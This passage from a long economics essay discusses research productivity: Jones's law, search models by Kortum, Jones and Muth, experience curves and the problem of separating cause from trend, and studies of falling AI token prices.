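|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 150 | 1.3% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 200 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.7% | 0.33 | 0.007 |

With a constant workforce, each researcher adds as much in year 100 as in year 0, but research productivity falls by two-thirds. That decline comes entirely from how productivity is measured. In Jones's law, this is the case where β is 1, and if λ is also 1, so is *r*. With a growing workforce, it takes seven times as many people to add the same 2 units in year 50, so each researcher contributes only a seventh as much, whichever measure is used.

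The American economy is closer to the second case. Research effort rose 23-fold, while total factor productivity rose about 3.3-fold if it grew by 1.64 per cent a year. Counting absolute gains instead of percentages, as Philippon does, therefore reduces the fall in research productivity from 41-fold to about 12-fold, so most of the decline remains.

If growth is additive, a slowing growth rate need not be a sign of trouble. But when effort grows exponentially, constant gains mean logarithmic returns to effort, so the log-log plot flattens instead of following a straight line. In the example with the growing workforce, the slope falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.25 in year 50 and 0.17 in year 100. Extending a line fitted to the first few decades would therefore overestimate the gains from further research.

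What's New Under the Sun also answers DeLong's question from within growth theory. Researchers use computers, instruments and other equipment that improve along with the rest of the economy. Suppose a country spends a fixed share of its output on research, and each unit of real spending produces a fixed number of ideas. When technology doubles, output and real research spending both double. The country then finds twice as many ideas a year, which keeps percentage growth constant.

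When research spending and wages both double, spending divided by wages stays the same. Models of this kind therefore predict constant percentage growth from a constant number of effective researchers, even though each unit of spending adds only a fixed amount. Bloom and colleagues tested that prediction, and it failed. The newsletter also offers a simpler defence, that people are used to steady percentage growth and want to know what it takes to sustain it.

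### When the additional researchers are copies

Past increases in research effort came from recruiting and training more people. If the next increase came instead from copies of a single able researcher, as it might if AI systems could do the work, only some of these explanations would still apply.

If the added researchers were copies of an AI system, the decline in ability would disappear, because the millionth copy would be as good as the first. On Ekerdt and Wu's figures, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort improves technology about 3.8-fold in the long run if new recruits keep getting weaker at the historical rate, and about 12-fold if they don't. With the growth rate that matches their sixfold increase in researchers, the improvements are 3.0-fold and 5.8-fold. All four estimates assume that λ is 1.

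Most of the burden of knowledge would probably disappear too, because the total training needed would no longer grow with the number of researchers. Harrison notes that an AI system able to read every relevant paper would not have this human limit, so forecasts based on human research might underestimate it. How much *r* would rise depends on how much of β comes from training and specialisation, which can't be determined from data on team sizes. If the easiest discoveries have already been made, copies would also be left with the harder ones.

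Research effort would continue to spread over more products if an economy used the copies to launch millions of new ones, but a company that assigned all of its copies to one technology would avoid this.

If the only problem is that each researcher achieves less, adding enough researchers solves it. But if Fort and colleagues are right, a much larger research workforce could produce many more inventions while the economy's other sources of growth stayed as weak as before. Copying researchers would do nothing about slow regulators, reluctant customers or whatever else has reduced the growth that doesn't come from patents. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws the same distinction.

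## Why searching for ideas could produce a power law

Jones's law gives a straight line only if β stays constant as technology improves, and the law doesn't explain why β would. Several researchers have looked for an explanation in how people find ideas. In their models, people try possibilities at random and keep only the best one so far.

Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) is an early example of this approach. It treats applied research as a search through a given distribution of possibilities that only basic research can shift.

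### Keeping the best of many draws

Suppose that each experiment produces one new idea for making a product, and that the idea's quality is random. The second idea has an even chance of beating the first. The third has one chance in three of being the best so far, and the thousandth has one chance in a thousand. This holds for any continuous distribution of quality, as long as the ideas' qualities are independent and the distribution never changes. On average, the best idea so far is set or replaced about 7.5 times in the first thousand experiments, and only about 9.6 times in the first 8,000.

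In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) used this property to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. If total draws grow by 4 per cent a year, researchers set roughly four records a year for every 100 products. A century later, they make 50 times as many draws each year but set records at the same rate.

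### How the tail determines the slope

Growth also depends on how much each record improves the technology, and so on how quickly very good ideas become rare in the tail of the distribution. Kortum uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea's quality exceeds *x* is x^(−a). If *a* is 3, one idea in eight exceeds 2, one in a thousand exceeds 10 and one in 8,000 exceeds 20.

The best of *N* draws is typically close to the level that one draw in *N* exceeds. Setting N × x^(−a) equal to 1 gives

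best of N draws ≈ N^(1/a).

With *a* = 3, the best of a thousand draws has a value of about 10, and it takes eight thousand draws to reach about 20. A log-log graph of the best value against the number of draws is a straight line with slope 1/*a*.

If each unit of research effort produces one draw, this is Jones's law with λ equal to 1 and β equal to *a*. The exponent β then measures how quickly ideas become rarer as they get better. The model also gives a reason to plot technology against cumulative effort, because the best idea depends on all the draws ever made. It makes no difference whether a thousand people make them in one year or ten people make them in a century.

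The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so extremely good ideas are rare but not vanishingly so. With *a* = 3, half of all records beat the previous best by more than 26 per cent, whether that best was 10 or 1,000. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the article, Kortum (1994) proves that only a Pareto distribution keeps the percentage size of records independent of the previous best.

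| Distribution of quality | Best of 1,000 | Best of 8,000 | Best of 1,000,000 | Log-log graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Straight, slope 1/3 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 9.0 | 13.8 | Keeps flattening |
| Even spread from 0 to 10 | 9.99 | 9.999 | 10.00 | Almost flat, below a ceiling |

In the exponential case, the chance of exceeding *x* is e^(−x), and the best idea grows as the natural logarithm of *N*. Every eightfold increase in draws adds about 2.1 to the quality of the best idea. The log-log slope is 1/ln *N*, which falls from 0.14 after a thousand draws to 0.07 after a million. If the number of draws grows exponentially, technology rises by a constant amount each period, as Philippon believes total factor productivity does. With the even spread, researchers come within 1 per cent of the ceiling after about a hundred draws.

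Luck also affects the result. With *a* = 3, the best of a thousand draws has a 90% chance of lying between about 7 and 27, and taking more draws does not narrow the spread in percentage terms. *Economic returns of research* warns that estimates of the return to research are very unstable if the value of discoveries follows a power law. Kortum gets a smooth line by averaging over many products, whereas a single product would show long plateaus and sudden jumps.

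### Combining ingredients

Kortum's result requires a Pareto tail. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, is uncomfortable assuming one, because economists usually explain the Pareto distributions of city sizes and incomes as results of growth. He instead treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients.

Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so *n* ingredients allow 2^n recipes. Ten ingredients allow 1,024, and twenty allow more than a million. If quality has an exponential tail, the best of 2^n recipes has a quality of about log(2^n), or 0.69 × n. That is about 69 for 100 ingredients and 139 for 200. Because the tail is thin, the best recipe's quality grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, but that number grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, so the best recipe's quality is proportional to *n*.

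This does not work for every thin tail, as Jones shows by comparing several distributions.

| Tail of the distribution | Best recipe grows in proportion to | Log-log graph against n |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin) | log n | Flattens |
| Normal (bell curve) | square root of n | Straight, slope 1/2 |
| Exponential | n | Straight, slope 1 |
| Log-normal (heavier) | exponential of the square root of n | Curves upward |

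The horizontal axis of these graphs shows the number of ingredients, not research effort. To connect the two, Jones assumes that researchers add ingredients according to his 1995 law, with *n* in place of *A*. If each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year, *n* rises in proportion to cumulative effort, and the slopes in the table also hold for effort. Otherwise, the slopes also depend on φ. With a normal distribution and λ equal to 1, for example, the American economy's *r* of 0.32 requires a φ of about −0.56, which means new ingredients become harder to add as their number grows. The model explains why a heavy tail isn't necessary, but nobody has explained the exponent φ.

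It also requires researchers to find the best of an enormous number of recipes. A computer that tested a billion recipes a second would take about 40 trillion years to try every combination of 100 ingredients. Jones suggests that people can discard most combinations at a glance, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. The economist George Akerlof reportedly said that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream". Jones's suggestion is plausible, but the formula then holds only if researchers never discard the best recipe by mistake.

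Jones also assumes that the qualities of different recipes are independent, although two recipes that share 99 of their 100 ingredients would probably perform similarly. He expects the result to hold if such correlations fade quickly, but leaves the question to later work.

Patent counts can be used to compare the two models. Kortum's model predicts a constant number of records each year when research effort grows steadily. In Jones's model, records become smaller in percentage terms, so steady growth requires more of them every year. American inventors received about 40,000 patents each year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's prediction. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received another 204,000 in the United States.

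Changes in patent law may explain part of this increase, but Jones finds that patents had already grown in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before the boom that followed those changes. He also reports that "breakthrough" patents, which other economists identified by the novelty and later influence of their text, rose more than 20-fold over the century. Jones concludes that the evidence favours his model, though he admits that nobody has a solid measure of innovation.

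The disagreement is partly about whose patents to count. Kortum left out patents by foreign inventors, mostly because they result from research outside the United States. Jones counts them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research rose, which is also hard to reconcile with Kortum's model, in which they should fall.

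### Search and falling costs

Manufacturers often measure progress by the cost of making one unit, which tends to fall as a power of cumulative production. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) derives this relation from random search within a fixed set of possible techniques.

In the simplest case, a production process has a single component, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The average lowest cost after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it is 0.1 after nine attempts and 0.01 after 99. When the current cost is *c*, a new attempt has probability *c* of being cheaper. A success halves the cost on average, so the next one takes about twice as many attempts.

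This is Kortum's result in different units. If costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, there is a one in ten chance that a cost is below 0.1, which is the same as 1/cost exceeding 10. So 1/cost has a Pareto distribution with *a* equal to 1. Evenly spread costs produce a power law, whereas evenly spread quality produced a ceiling, because a cost can keep halving as it approaches zero.

Muth's theory also fits several departures from a straight line in real cost data. Costs often fall slowly at first, decline irregularly and eventually level off. Muth complained that existing theories either failed to match the main facts or assumed what they were trying to explain.

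Most products have many parts, and changing one part can force changes in others. Auerswald and colleagues extended Muth's model to such products in 2000, and McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified the extended model so that they could derive its slope mathematically. In the simplified model, each attempt at innovation has three steps:

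1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new costs for that component and the others that depend on it, *d* components in total.
3. Keep the new versions only if their combined cost is lower.

The chance of success is roughly proportional to the current cost raised to the power *d*, the number of components a change affects. Halving the cost therefore halves the chance of the next success if a change affects one component, and reduces it to an eighth if a change affects three. McNerney and colleagues find that cost eventually falls as the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γ × d), where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component. For costs evenly spread between 0 and 1, γ is 1.

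| Components that each change affects (d) | Size of slope if γ = 1 | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Increase in attempts needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 1/2 | 29% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 1/3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 4 | 1/4 | 16% | 16-fold |

Studies of manufacturing often find a fall of about 20 per cent per doubling, so a *d* of 3 gives a realistic slope. The total number of components doesn't affect the slope, although a product with more of them takes longer to reach the straight line.

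In real designs, some components are harder to change than others. Suppose engineers can improve one component only by making changes that affect four components, but can improve any other component with changes that affect two. The difficult component eventually accounts for most of the cost, and the slope settles at 1/4. Costs then stay level for long periods and drop suddenly whenever somebody improves that component. If several components are equally difficult, the drops average out and progress is steadier.

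Engineers can estimate *d* from the matrices many of them already draw up to show which parts of a product affect which others. The model therefore predicts, without using past costs, that simpler designs should improve faster. But a matrix of whole systems, such as a car's fuel and electrical systems, may give a different *d* from a matrix of individual parts. McNerney and colleagues also acknowledge that γ is hard to measure independently and that nobody records the number of attempts, so a test would have to use production, research spending or time instead. MIT News reported in 2011 that the researchers were only then moving on to test the model on many technologies.

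### Whether a straight line is natural

These models show that a simple process can keep β constant without anyone coordinating it. The claim that research naturally produces a straight line is stronger, because search produces one only under particular assumptions.

The most important assumption is the shape of the tail. Jones's theorem applies to any continuous distribution, so one can choose a tail to match almost any curve. For example, if the logarithm of quality follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, a constant number of draws each year produces exponential growth, as in Romer's model. Jones considers this an illustration and not a realistic theory, partly because it implies much more inequality between firms than exists.

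Kortum chose the Pareto distribution because productivity had grown steadily, so steady growth isn't independent evidence for that distribution. Muth's complaint about theories that assume their conclusion applies here too.

Muth's own result needs a weaker assumption, since many cost distributions look like a power law close to zero. But costs must be able to approach zero. Suppose raw materials keep the cost above 0.05 and the rest falls as in the single-component example. The cost is then 0.145 after nine attempts, 0.060 after 99 and 0.051 after 999. Without the floor, the cost after 999 attempts would be 0.001.

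The argument also assumes that the distribution stays the same while researchers search it, but in practice they usually start from the best existing design. If each attempt had the same chance of improving that design by 1 per cent, however good it already was, percentage gains would never get harder and β would be zero. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better than blind search.

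Kortum's 1997 article allows past research to improve the distribution, but only within limits, because a strong effect would contradict the fall in patents per researcher. Suppose the quality of a typical new idea rises as N^0.2. With *a* = 3, the line is still straight, but its slope is 0.53 instead of 0.33. The slope alone can't show how much progress comes from a heavy tail and how much from better starting points.

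The best independent check would be to measure the quality of individual ideas. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reviews studies of how much money inventions make. The values of new drugs are compatible with a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 2/3, which would imply a slope of 1.5. But the values of about 800 important patents fit a log-normal distribution best, and the full sample strongly contradicts a power law. Money is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a modest improvement to a popular product can earn more than a major improvement to one that few people need.

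Economists have also estimated the slope directly by comparing productivity growth with growth in the stock of past research. Kortum reports that these estimates are generally below 0.1, which implies an *a* above 10. With slopes that low, industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of productivity growth in his model. The evidence on the tail exponent therefore ranges from 2/3 to above 10, and the corresponding slopes differ by a factor of more than 15.

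Another possible check is the size of individual improvements. For computer chips, the model, taken literally, implies an *a* of 0.2 from Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2. Half of all records would then beat the previous best by a factor of more than 32, whereas the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

This doesn't rule out a search model, because chip density depends on many separate manufacturing steps. Suppose that density is the product of the qualities of 25 steps, each with an *a* of 5, and that researchers divide their draws equally among the steps. The overall slope is then 25 divided by 5, or 5, which matches the *r* estimated for chips, even though the median record improves its own step by only 15 per cent. So the same slope can come from one very heavy tail or from many fairly thin ones.

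### How much data it takes to tell the curves apart

Checking whether the log-log graph bends may not identify the tail, because the bend can be too small to notice even over a large increase in effort. Suppose a field goes from 1,000 to 100,000 draws, and a forecaster draws a straight line through the first and last points on log-log axes. The table compares that line with the typical best idea under two distributions that do not produce a power law. In the log-normal case, the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

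| Number of draws | Exponential: best idea | Exponential: straight line | Log-normal: best idea | Log-normal: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 22 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 41 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 71 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 116 | 128 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 24.8 | 274 | 415 |

Halfway along the observed range, the line is only 3 to 4 per cent too low. If the data covered a tenfold increase instead of a hundredfold one, the gap would be about 1 per cent. Errors in measuring technology are usually larger than that, and so is the effect of luck on a single product.

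Statisticians have the same problem when they try to identify a distribution directly. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) examined 24 data sets that might follow power laws. Nine of them, including city sizes and citation counts for scientific papers, could plausibly have followed either a power law or a log-normal distribution.

Tails of different distributions are easiest to tell apart at their extreme end, where there are few cases and where the best ideas in a search model come from. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018), a study of scientific citations, fitted a power law to part of the tail of a log-normal distribution. The two matched over a large section and clearly separated only in the last 20 of 1,500 points.

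According to a common rule of thumb, a convincing power law should stay straight on a log-log plot over at least a hundredfold range on both axes. With a slope of 1/3, a hundredfold rise on the vertical axis would take a millionfold increase in cumulative effort. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy, yearly research effort rose 23-fold and technology only about 3.3-fold. Transistor counts rose more than a millionfold, but yearly research effort in the chip industry rose only 18-fold.

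For a small extrapolation, it may not matter much which curve is right. In the example, extending the line over another tenfold increase in draws overestimates technology by 8 to 10 per cent. Extending it over a thousandfold increase overestimates technology by about a third if the tail is exponential and by about half if it is log-normal.

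## Prices, cumulative production and the problem of separating cause from trend

Unrelated trends can form a straight line on a log-log graph. Economists and engineers have studied this problem most closely in manufacturing, because many products have long records of prices and output. Their graphs show cumulative production on the horizontal axis, so they reflect research effort only indirectly.

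### Wright's aircraft and the experience curve

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described the best-known line of this kind in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). The labour cost of an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) points out that this figure covers only labour costs. Later writers extended the relation, now known as the experience curve, to total costs, and to prices where costs were secret.

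Engineers even use the curve for products that hardly anyone has made yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to magnets and lasers for fusion power plants, in the form

average cost per unit = a × X^b,

where *X* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* is the slope, which is negative. The fall in cost per doubling is 1 − 2^b, so Wright's 20 per cent corresponds to a slope of −0.32. If the first magnet costs $1 million, the average cost is $800,000 after two magnets, $640,000 after four and about $230,000 after a hundred.

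Cumulative production can rise without any research. A factory that keeps building the same aircraft may cut its costs because workers get faster and foremen find a better order of assembly. Economists call this learning by doing, since the improvement is a by-product of making the goods. Research takes time and money of its own, and a laboratory can do it for years before selling anything. Search models like Muth's can produce a power law in either case, provided the number of attempts at improvement rises in proportion to the quantity on the horizontal axis.

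Successful products attract both production and research, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* lists several possible causes of the curve, including that firms do more research as their production grows. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that a curve with production as its only variable attributes all the gains from research to learning by doing.

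Ignoring research can greatly exaggerate the effect of learning by doing. Suppose that cumulative production grows by 30 per cent a year and cumulative research by 10 per cent, and that the log-log slope of cost is −0.3 for production and −1.5 for research, each with the other held constant. Doubling production alone would then cut the cost by 19 per cent. But a log-log graph of cost against production would have a slope of about −0.84, because research grows over the same period. Attributing that whole slope to learning by doing would imply that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 44 per cent.

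Adding research as a second variable solves the problem only if the growth rates of research and production changed at different times. If both grew at constant rates, no regression can separate their effects, even if one grew much faster than the other.

### Why two steady trends always make a straight line

Devendra Sahal showed in *A Theory of Progress Functions* (1979) that an experience curve appears whenever price and output both change at constant percentage rates. Let the price fall at a continuous rate *m*, so that after *t* years

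log price = log P0 − m × t.

If output has grown at a continuous rate *g* for a long time, cumulative output *X* grows at that rate too:

log X = log X0 + g × t.

Solving the second equation for *t* and putting the result into the first gives

log price = constant − (m/g) × log X.

This is Wright's relation with a slope of −m/g, although the derivation never assumed that output affects the price.

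For a price that falls by 20 per cent a year, *m* is 0.223, and for output that grows by 30 per cent a year, *g* is 0.262. The slope is therefore about −0.85, and the price falls by 45 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. Cumulative output doubles every 2.6 years, so the 45 per cent is how far the price falls in 2.6 years, whatever the cause.

The next table keeps the price falling by 20 per cent a year and changes only the growth of output.

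| Growth of output | Slope | Fall in price per doubling of cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | −2.34 | 80% |
| 30% a year | −0.85 | 45% |
| 60% a year | −0.47 | 28% |
| 100% a year | −0.32 | 20% |

The last row matches Wright's figure exactly, even if production had no effect on the price. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, the economist William Nordhaus considered slopes between 0 and −0.5 realistic. That range would cast doubt on the first two rows but not the last two.

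Causation can also run from price to output. Suppose a price falls by 20 per cent a year for some outside reason, and customers buy about 1.18 per cent more for every 1 per cent fall in price. Output then grows by 30 per cent a year, and the graph again has a slope of −0.85. The slope then measures how customers respond to prices, and a subsidy for production would not make the product cheaper to build.

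A good fit is weak evidence against these possibilities, because cumulative totals are smooth. When output grows by 30 per cent a year, the latest year accounts for 23 per cent of everything ever made. If that year's output is half what was expected, the total is only about 12 per cent lower. At 5 per cent growth, the same shortfall lowers the total by 2.4 per cent. A cumulative total also never falls, so it resembles other upward trends.

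Suppose a price falls by an average of 20 per cent a year for 20 years, and in a typical year is about 10 per cent above or below its trend. Any other series that grows steadily over the same period will account for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the price. Comparing yearly changes is a harder test, because if production drives the price, the price should fall fastest in years when cumulative output grows fastest.

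### The forecasting contests

One way to compare the two explanations is to see which would have predicted past prices better. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013) did this for 62 technologies. For each year in the record, they fitted six formulas to the data available up to then and compared the forecasts with what happened later. The formulas included Wright's and a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production.

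Wright's formula forecast best, but the time trend was nearly as accurate. The economists also found that production had tended to grow exponentially, so Sahal's condition held well enough for the two formulas to give nearly the same forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, study the time trend on its own, using data on 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's change is an average fall plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the resulting cost, so forecast errors accumulate. If the shocks were independent and typically about 10 per cent, a forecast 25 years ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6, even if the forecaster knew the average rate exactly. Their model also allows shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated.

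François Lafond and colleagues compared the two formulas again in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). When one formula predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's formula was only slightly more accurate. It did somewhat better over the longest periods, but the economists put little weight on this result because it came from so few forecasts.

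Which formula is right hardly matters for predicting the price of solar panels as long as both trends continue, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to pay for more production. These comparisons can't show which one is right, because the formulas disagree only when production departs from its trend.

### Wars and other breaks in the trend

Suppose a price has fallen by 20 per cent a year while output grew by 30 per cent a year, and output growth then changes. The table gives the price ten years later as a percentage of its level when growth changed.

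| Growth of output after the change | Price if cumulative output drives it | Price if time drives it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | 3% | 11% |
| 30% a year | 11% | 11% |
| None | 33% | 11% |

Ten years of unchanged growth reveal nothing about the cause, whereas a boom or a standstill changes the predicted price about threefold.

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production during the Second World War. The government ordered weapons because it needed them, not because prices had fallen, which largely rules out lower prices as the cause of higher output. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a time trend independent of it. Attributing the whole fall to experience would therefore roughly double its estimated effect.

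Even the wartime evidence does not isolate the effect of learning, because investment rose along with production. Economists long treated the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers to a standard design, as a clear case of learning by doing. The labour needed for each ship fell steeply, supposedly with little new equipment. Peter Thompson (2001) re-examined the records in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* and found that the yards had invested heavily in equipment during the programme. This investment explained much of the gain that others had attributed to learning, and some of the rest reflected lower quality.

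Without a war, researchers can try to trace a fall in cost to its engineering causes. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) did this for solar modules between 1980 and 2012 in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. Public and private research contributed most, and after 2001 economies of scale from larger factories became nearly as important. An experience curve for solar power would attribute the whole fall in cost to cumulative production. Production did contribute indirectly, since firms build larger factories when they expect more sales, but much of the curve's slope reflects research.

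### Testing research effort against no effect

Research effort and technology also tend to grow steadily, so a line fitted to them has the same weakness. In Jones's law, λ is zero if effort has no effect on the pace of progress. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho treat rejecting that hypothesis as the minimum requirement for using a measure of effort in forecasting. They report that measures of effort often fail this test, meaning that adding them to the model doesn't significantly improve its fit.

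In US data from 1948 to 2014, Bloom and colleagues' series for research effort and total factor productivity have a correlation of 0.974. When two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating their effects falls by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ρ²), so these 67 years of data are about as useful for that purpose as three independent observations.

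The best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. The data are compatible with no effect, and also with a stronger effect than Bloom and colleagues assumed when they set λ to 1. If effort had no effect, chance alone would improve the fit at least this much about 13 per cent of the time (p = 0.13). When the researchers refitted the model to 100 simulated variations of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that additional researchers slowed progress.

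This result weakens the researchers' estimate of about 0.25 for *r*, because that estimate comes only from the simulations in which λ was positive. Its small standard error, 0.06, therefore depends on the assumption that effort matters. The result doesn't show that research is useless, though, because a test with so little independent information could easily miss a large effect.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho conclude that anyone who believes a growing research workforce drove American productivity must believe it for other reasons. Such reasons exist, since shrinking transistors took research, and engineers can often name the project behind a particular improvement. But we can know that research produced an improvement without knowing how much faster it would have come with twice as many researchers.

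Computer chess gives a clearer result because effort did not follow progress so closely. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day. This time the p-value was about 0.004. They also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data, with and without an effect of effort, and used both versions to predict the rest. They chose that cut-off so that the fitted data would include a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. The version with effort gave the actual outcome about 16 times the probability that the other version did, which the researchers consider only a slight advantage.

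Reverse causation is possible here too, since developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that affects progress only by changing effort, much as military orders changed wartime production. The researchers looked for such a factor in chess but did not find one.

### The price of AI

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports. That is a fall of about 19-fold a year.

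Prices fell at very different rates for other levels of performance. Epoch AI compared token prices for models that reached the same scores on six benchmarks and found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines all came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would persist.

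Answers can become more expensive even when token prices fall, because newer models often produce long chains of reasoning before they respond. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. Over a similar period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

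Gundlach and colleagues also tried to isolate algorithmic progress by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of using these models close to the cost of the hardware. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, their prices fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance became 30 per cent cheaper each year, and dividing by that improvement gives an estimate of 3.2-fold a year for algorithmic progress.

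This estimate has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 and depends heavily on which models Gundlach and colleagues include. When they used all open-weight models instead of only those with the best value, the factor was 0.85, which would mean that algorithms had become slightly less efficient. They prefer the narrower group because cost-conscious customers choose from it and developers of the other models may have been aiming for speed or for skills that the benchmark doesn't test.

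Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman extended the record to 2026 in *The Plunging Price of Thought*. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47 per cent each quarter, or 13-fold each year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists their figures for older technologies, which range from 1.05-fold a year for American household electricity to 1.84-fold for DNA sequencing. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that the older series track the market prices of more uniform products.

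Their data also show that prices fall fastest for new capabilities. On average, the price of achieving a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, but by only 32 per cent a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. One possible reason, given in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profits, and the cost of producing the answers has fallen more slowly than the price.

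Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the slowest price decline. Zhu measured the average relation between price and capability across the market instead of following the cheapest model. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold. The prices of individual models barely changed. The decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and half of it occurred in two months. From January to July 2026, the price at constant capability did not fall.

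Zhu's estimate of the decline ranges from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year, depending on the treatment of measurement error and the benchmarks used to define capability. Leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data slowed the estimated decline because it changed the gaps between models, though it hardly changed their ranking. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a faster decline, but its last month of data came from a different source. The November revision drops that month and withdraws the earlier result for the price of a completed task, for which the data could not show whether the price had fallen or risen.

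| What is priced | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level | 2022–2024 | 19-fold |
| Tokens from a model with a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Running a benchmark at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Tokens at constant capability, market average | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |

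All of these studies measure prices against calendar time. Nobody seems to have published a graph of AI prices against cumulative research effort or cumulative output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closest. It uses Gundlach and colleagues' 3.2-fold decline as one of four estimates of how fast AI systems become more efficient, and gives it half of the total weight, but does not fit a line relating prices to effort.

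Such a line would be easy to produce and to misread. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the output of AI systems had grown steadily at that rate, Zhu's price index would give a slope of −0.33, or a fall of 21 per cent per doubling of cumulative output. Wright found almost exactly the same fall for aircraft, but the slope here is only the growth rate of the price index divided by the assumed growth rate of output. Using Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold decline instead gives a fall of 69 per cent per doubling.

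Putting research effort on the horizontal axis would not separate cause from trend. If effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the slope would be −0.46 with Zhu's index and −2.3 with the 13-fold decline. Researchers would need a period in which effort or output suddenly sped up or slowed down to find out which of them drives the price. The price series cover only a few years, and AI companies publish only scattered figures for how much research they do and how many tokens they sell.

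## Slopes estimated for algorithms and AI software

AI companies publish too little about their research for anyone to plot a reliable line for the leading language models. Researchers have instead estimated *r* for chess programs, image recognition and other software whose inputs and gains are easier to measure. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 3.5, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the American economy. Real differences between fields explain part of that spread, but much of it comes from choices about who counts as a researcher and what counts as progress.

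### Four methods

Most of the estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production*, in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compare four methods. The simplest, the ratio of growth rates, needs only two numbers but can be badly wrong when growth is not balanced, especially if λ is small.

Linear regression uses the whole record instead of two averages. Taking logarithms of Jones's law gives

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β × log A + λ × log I.

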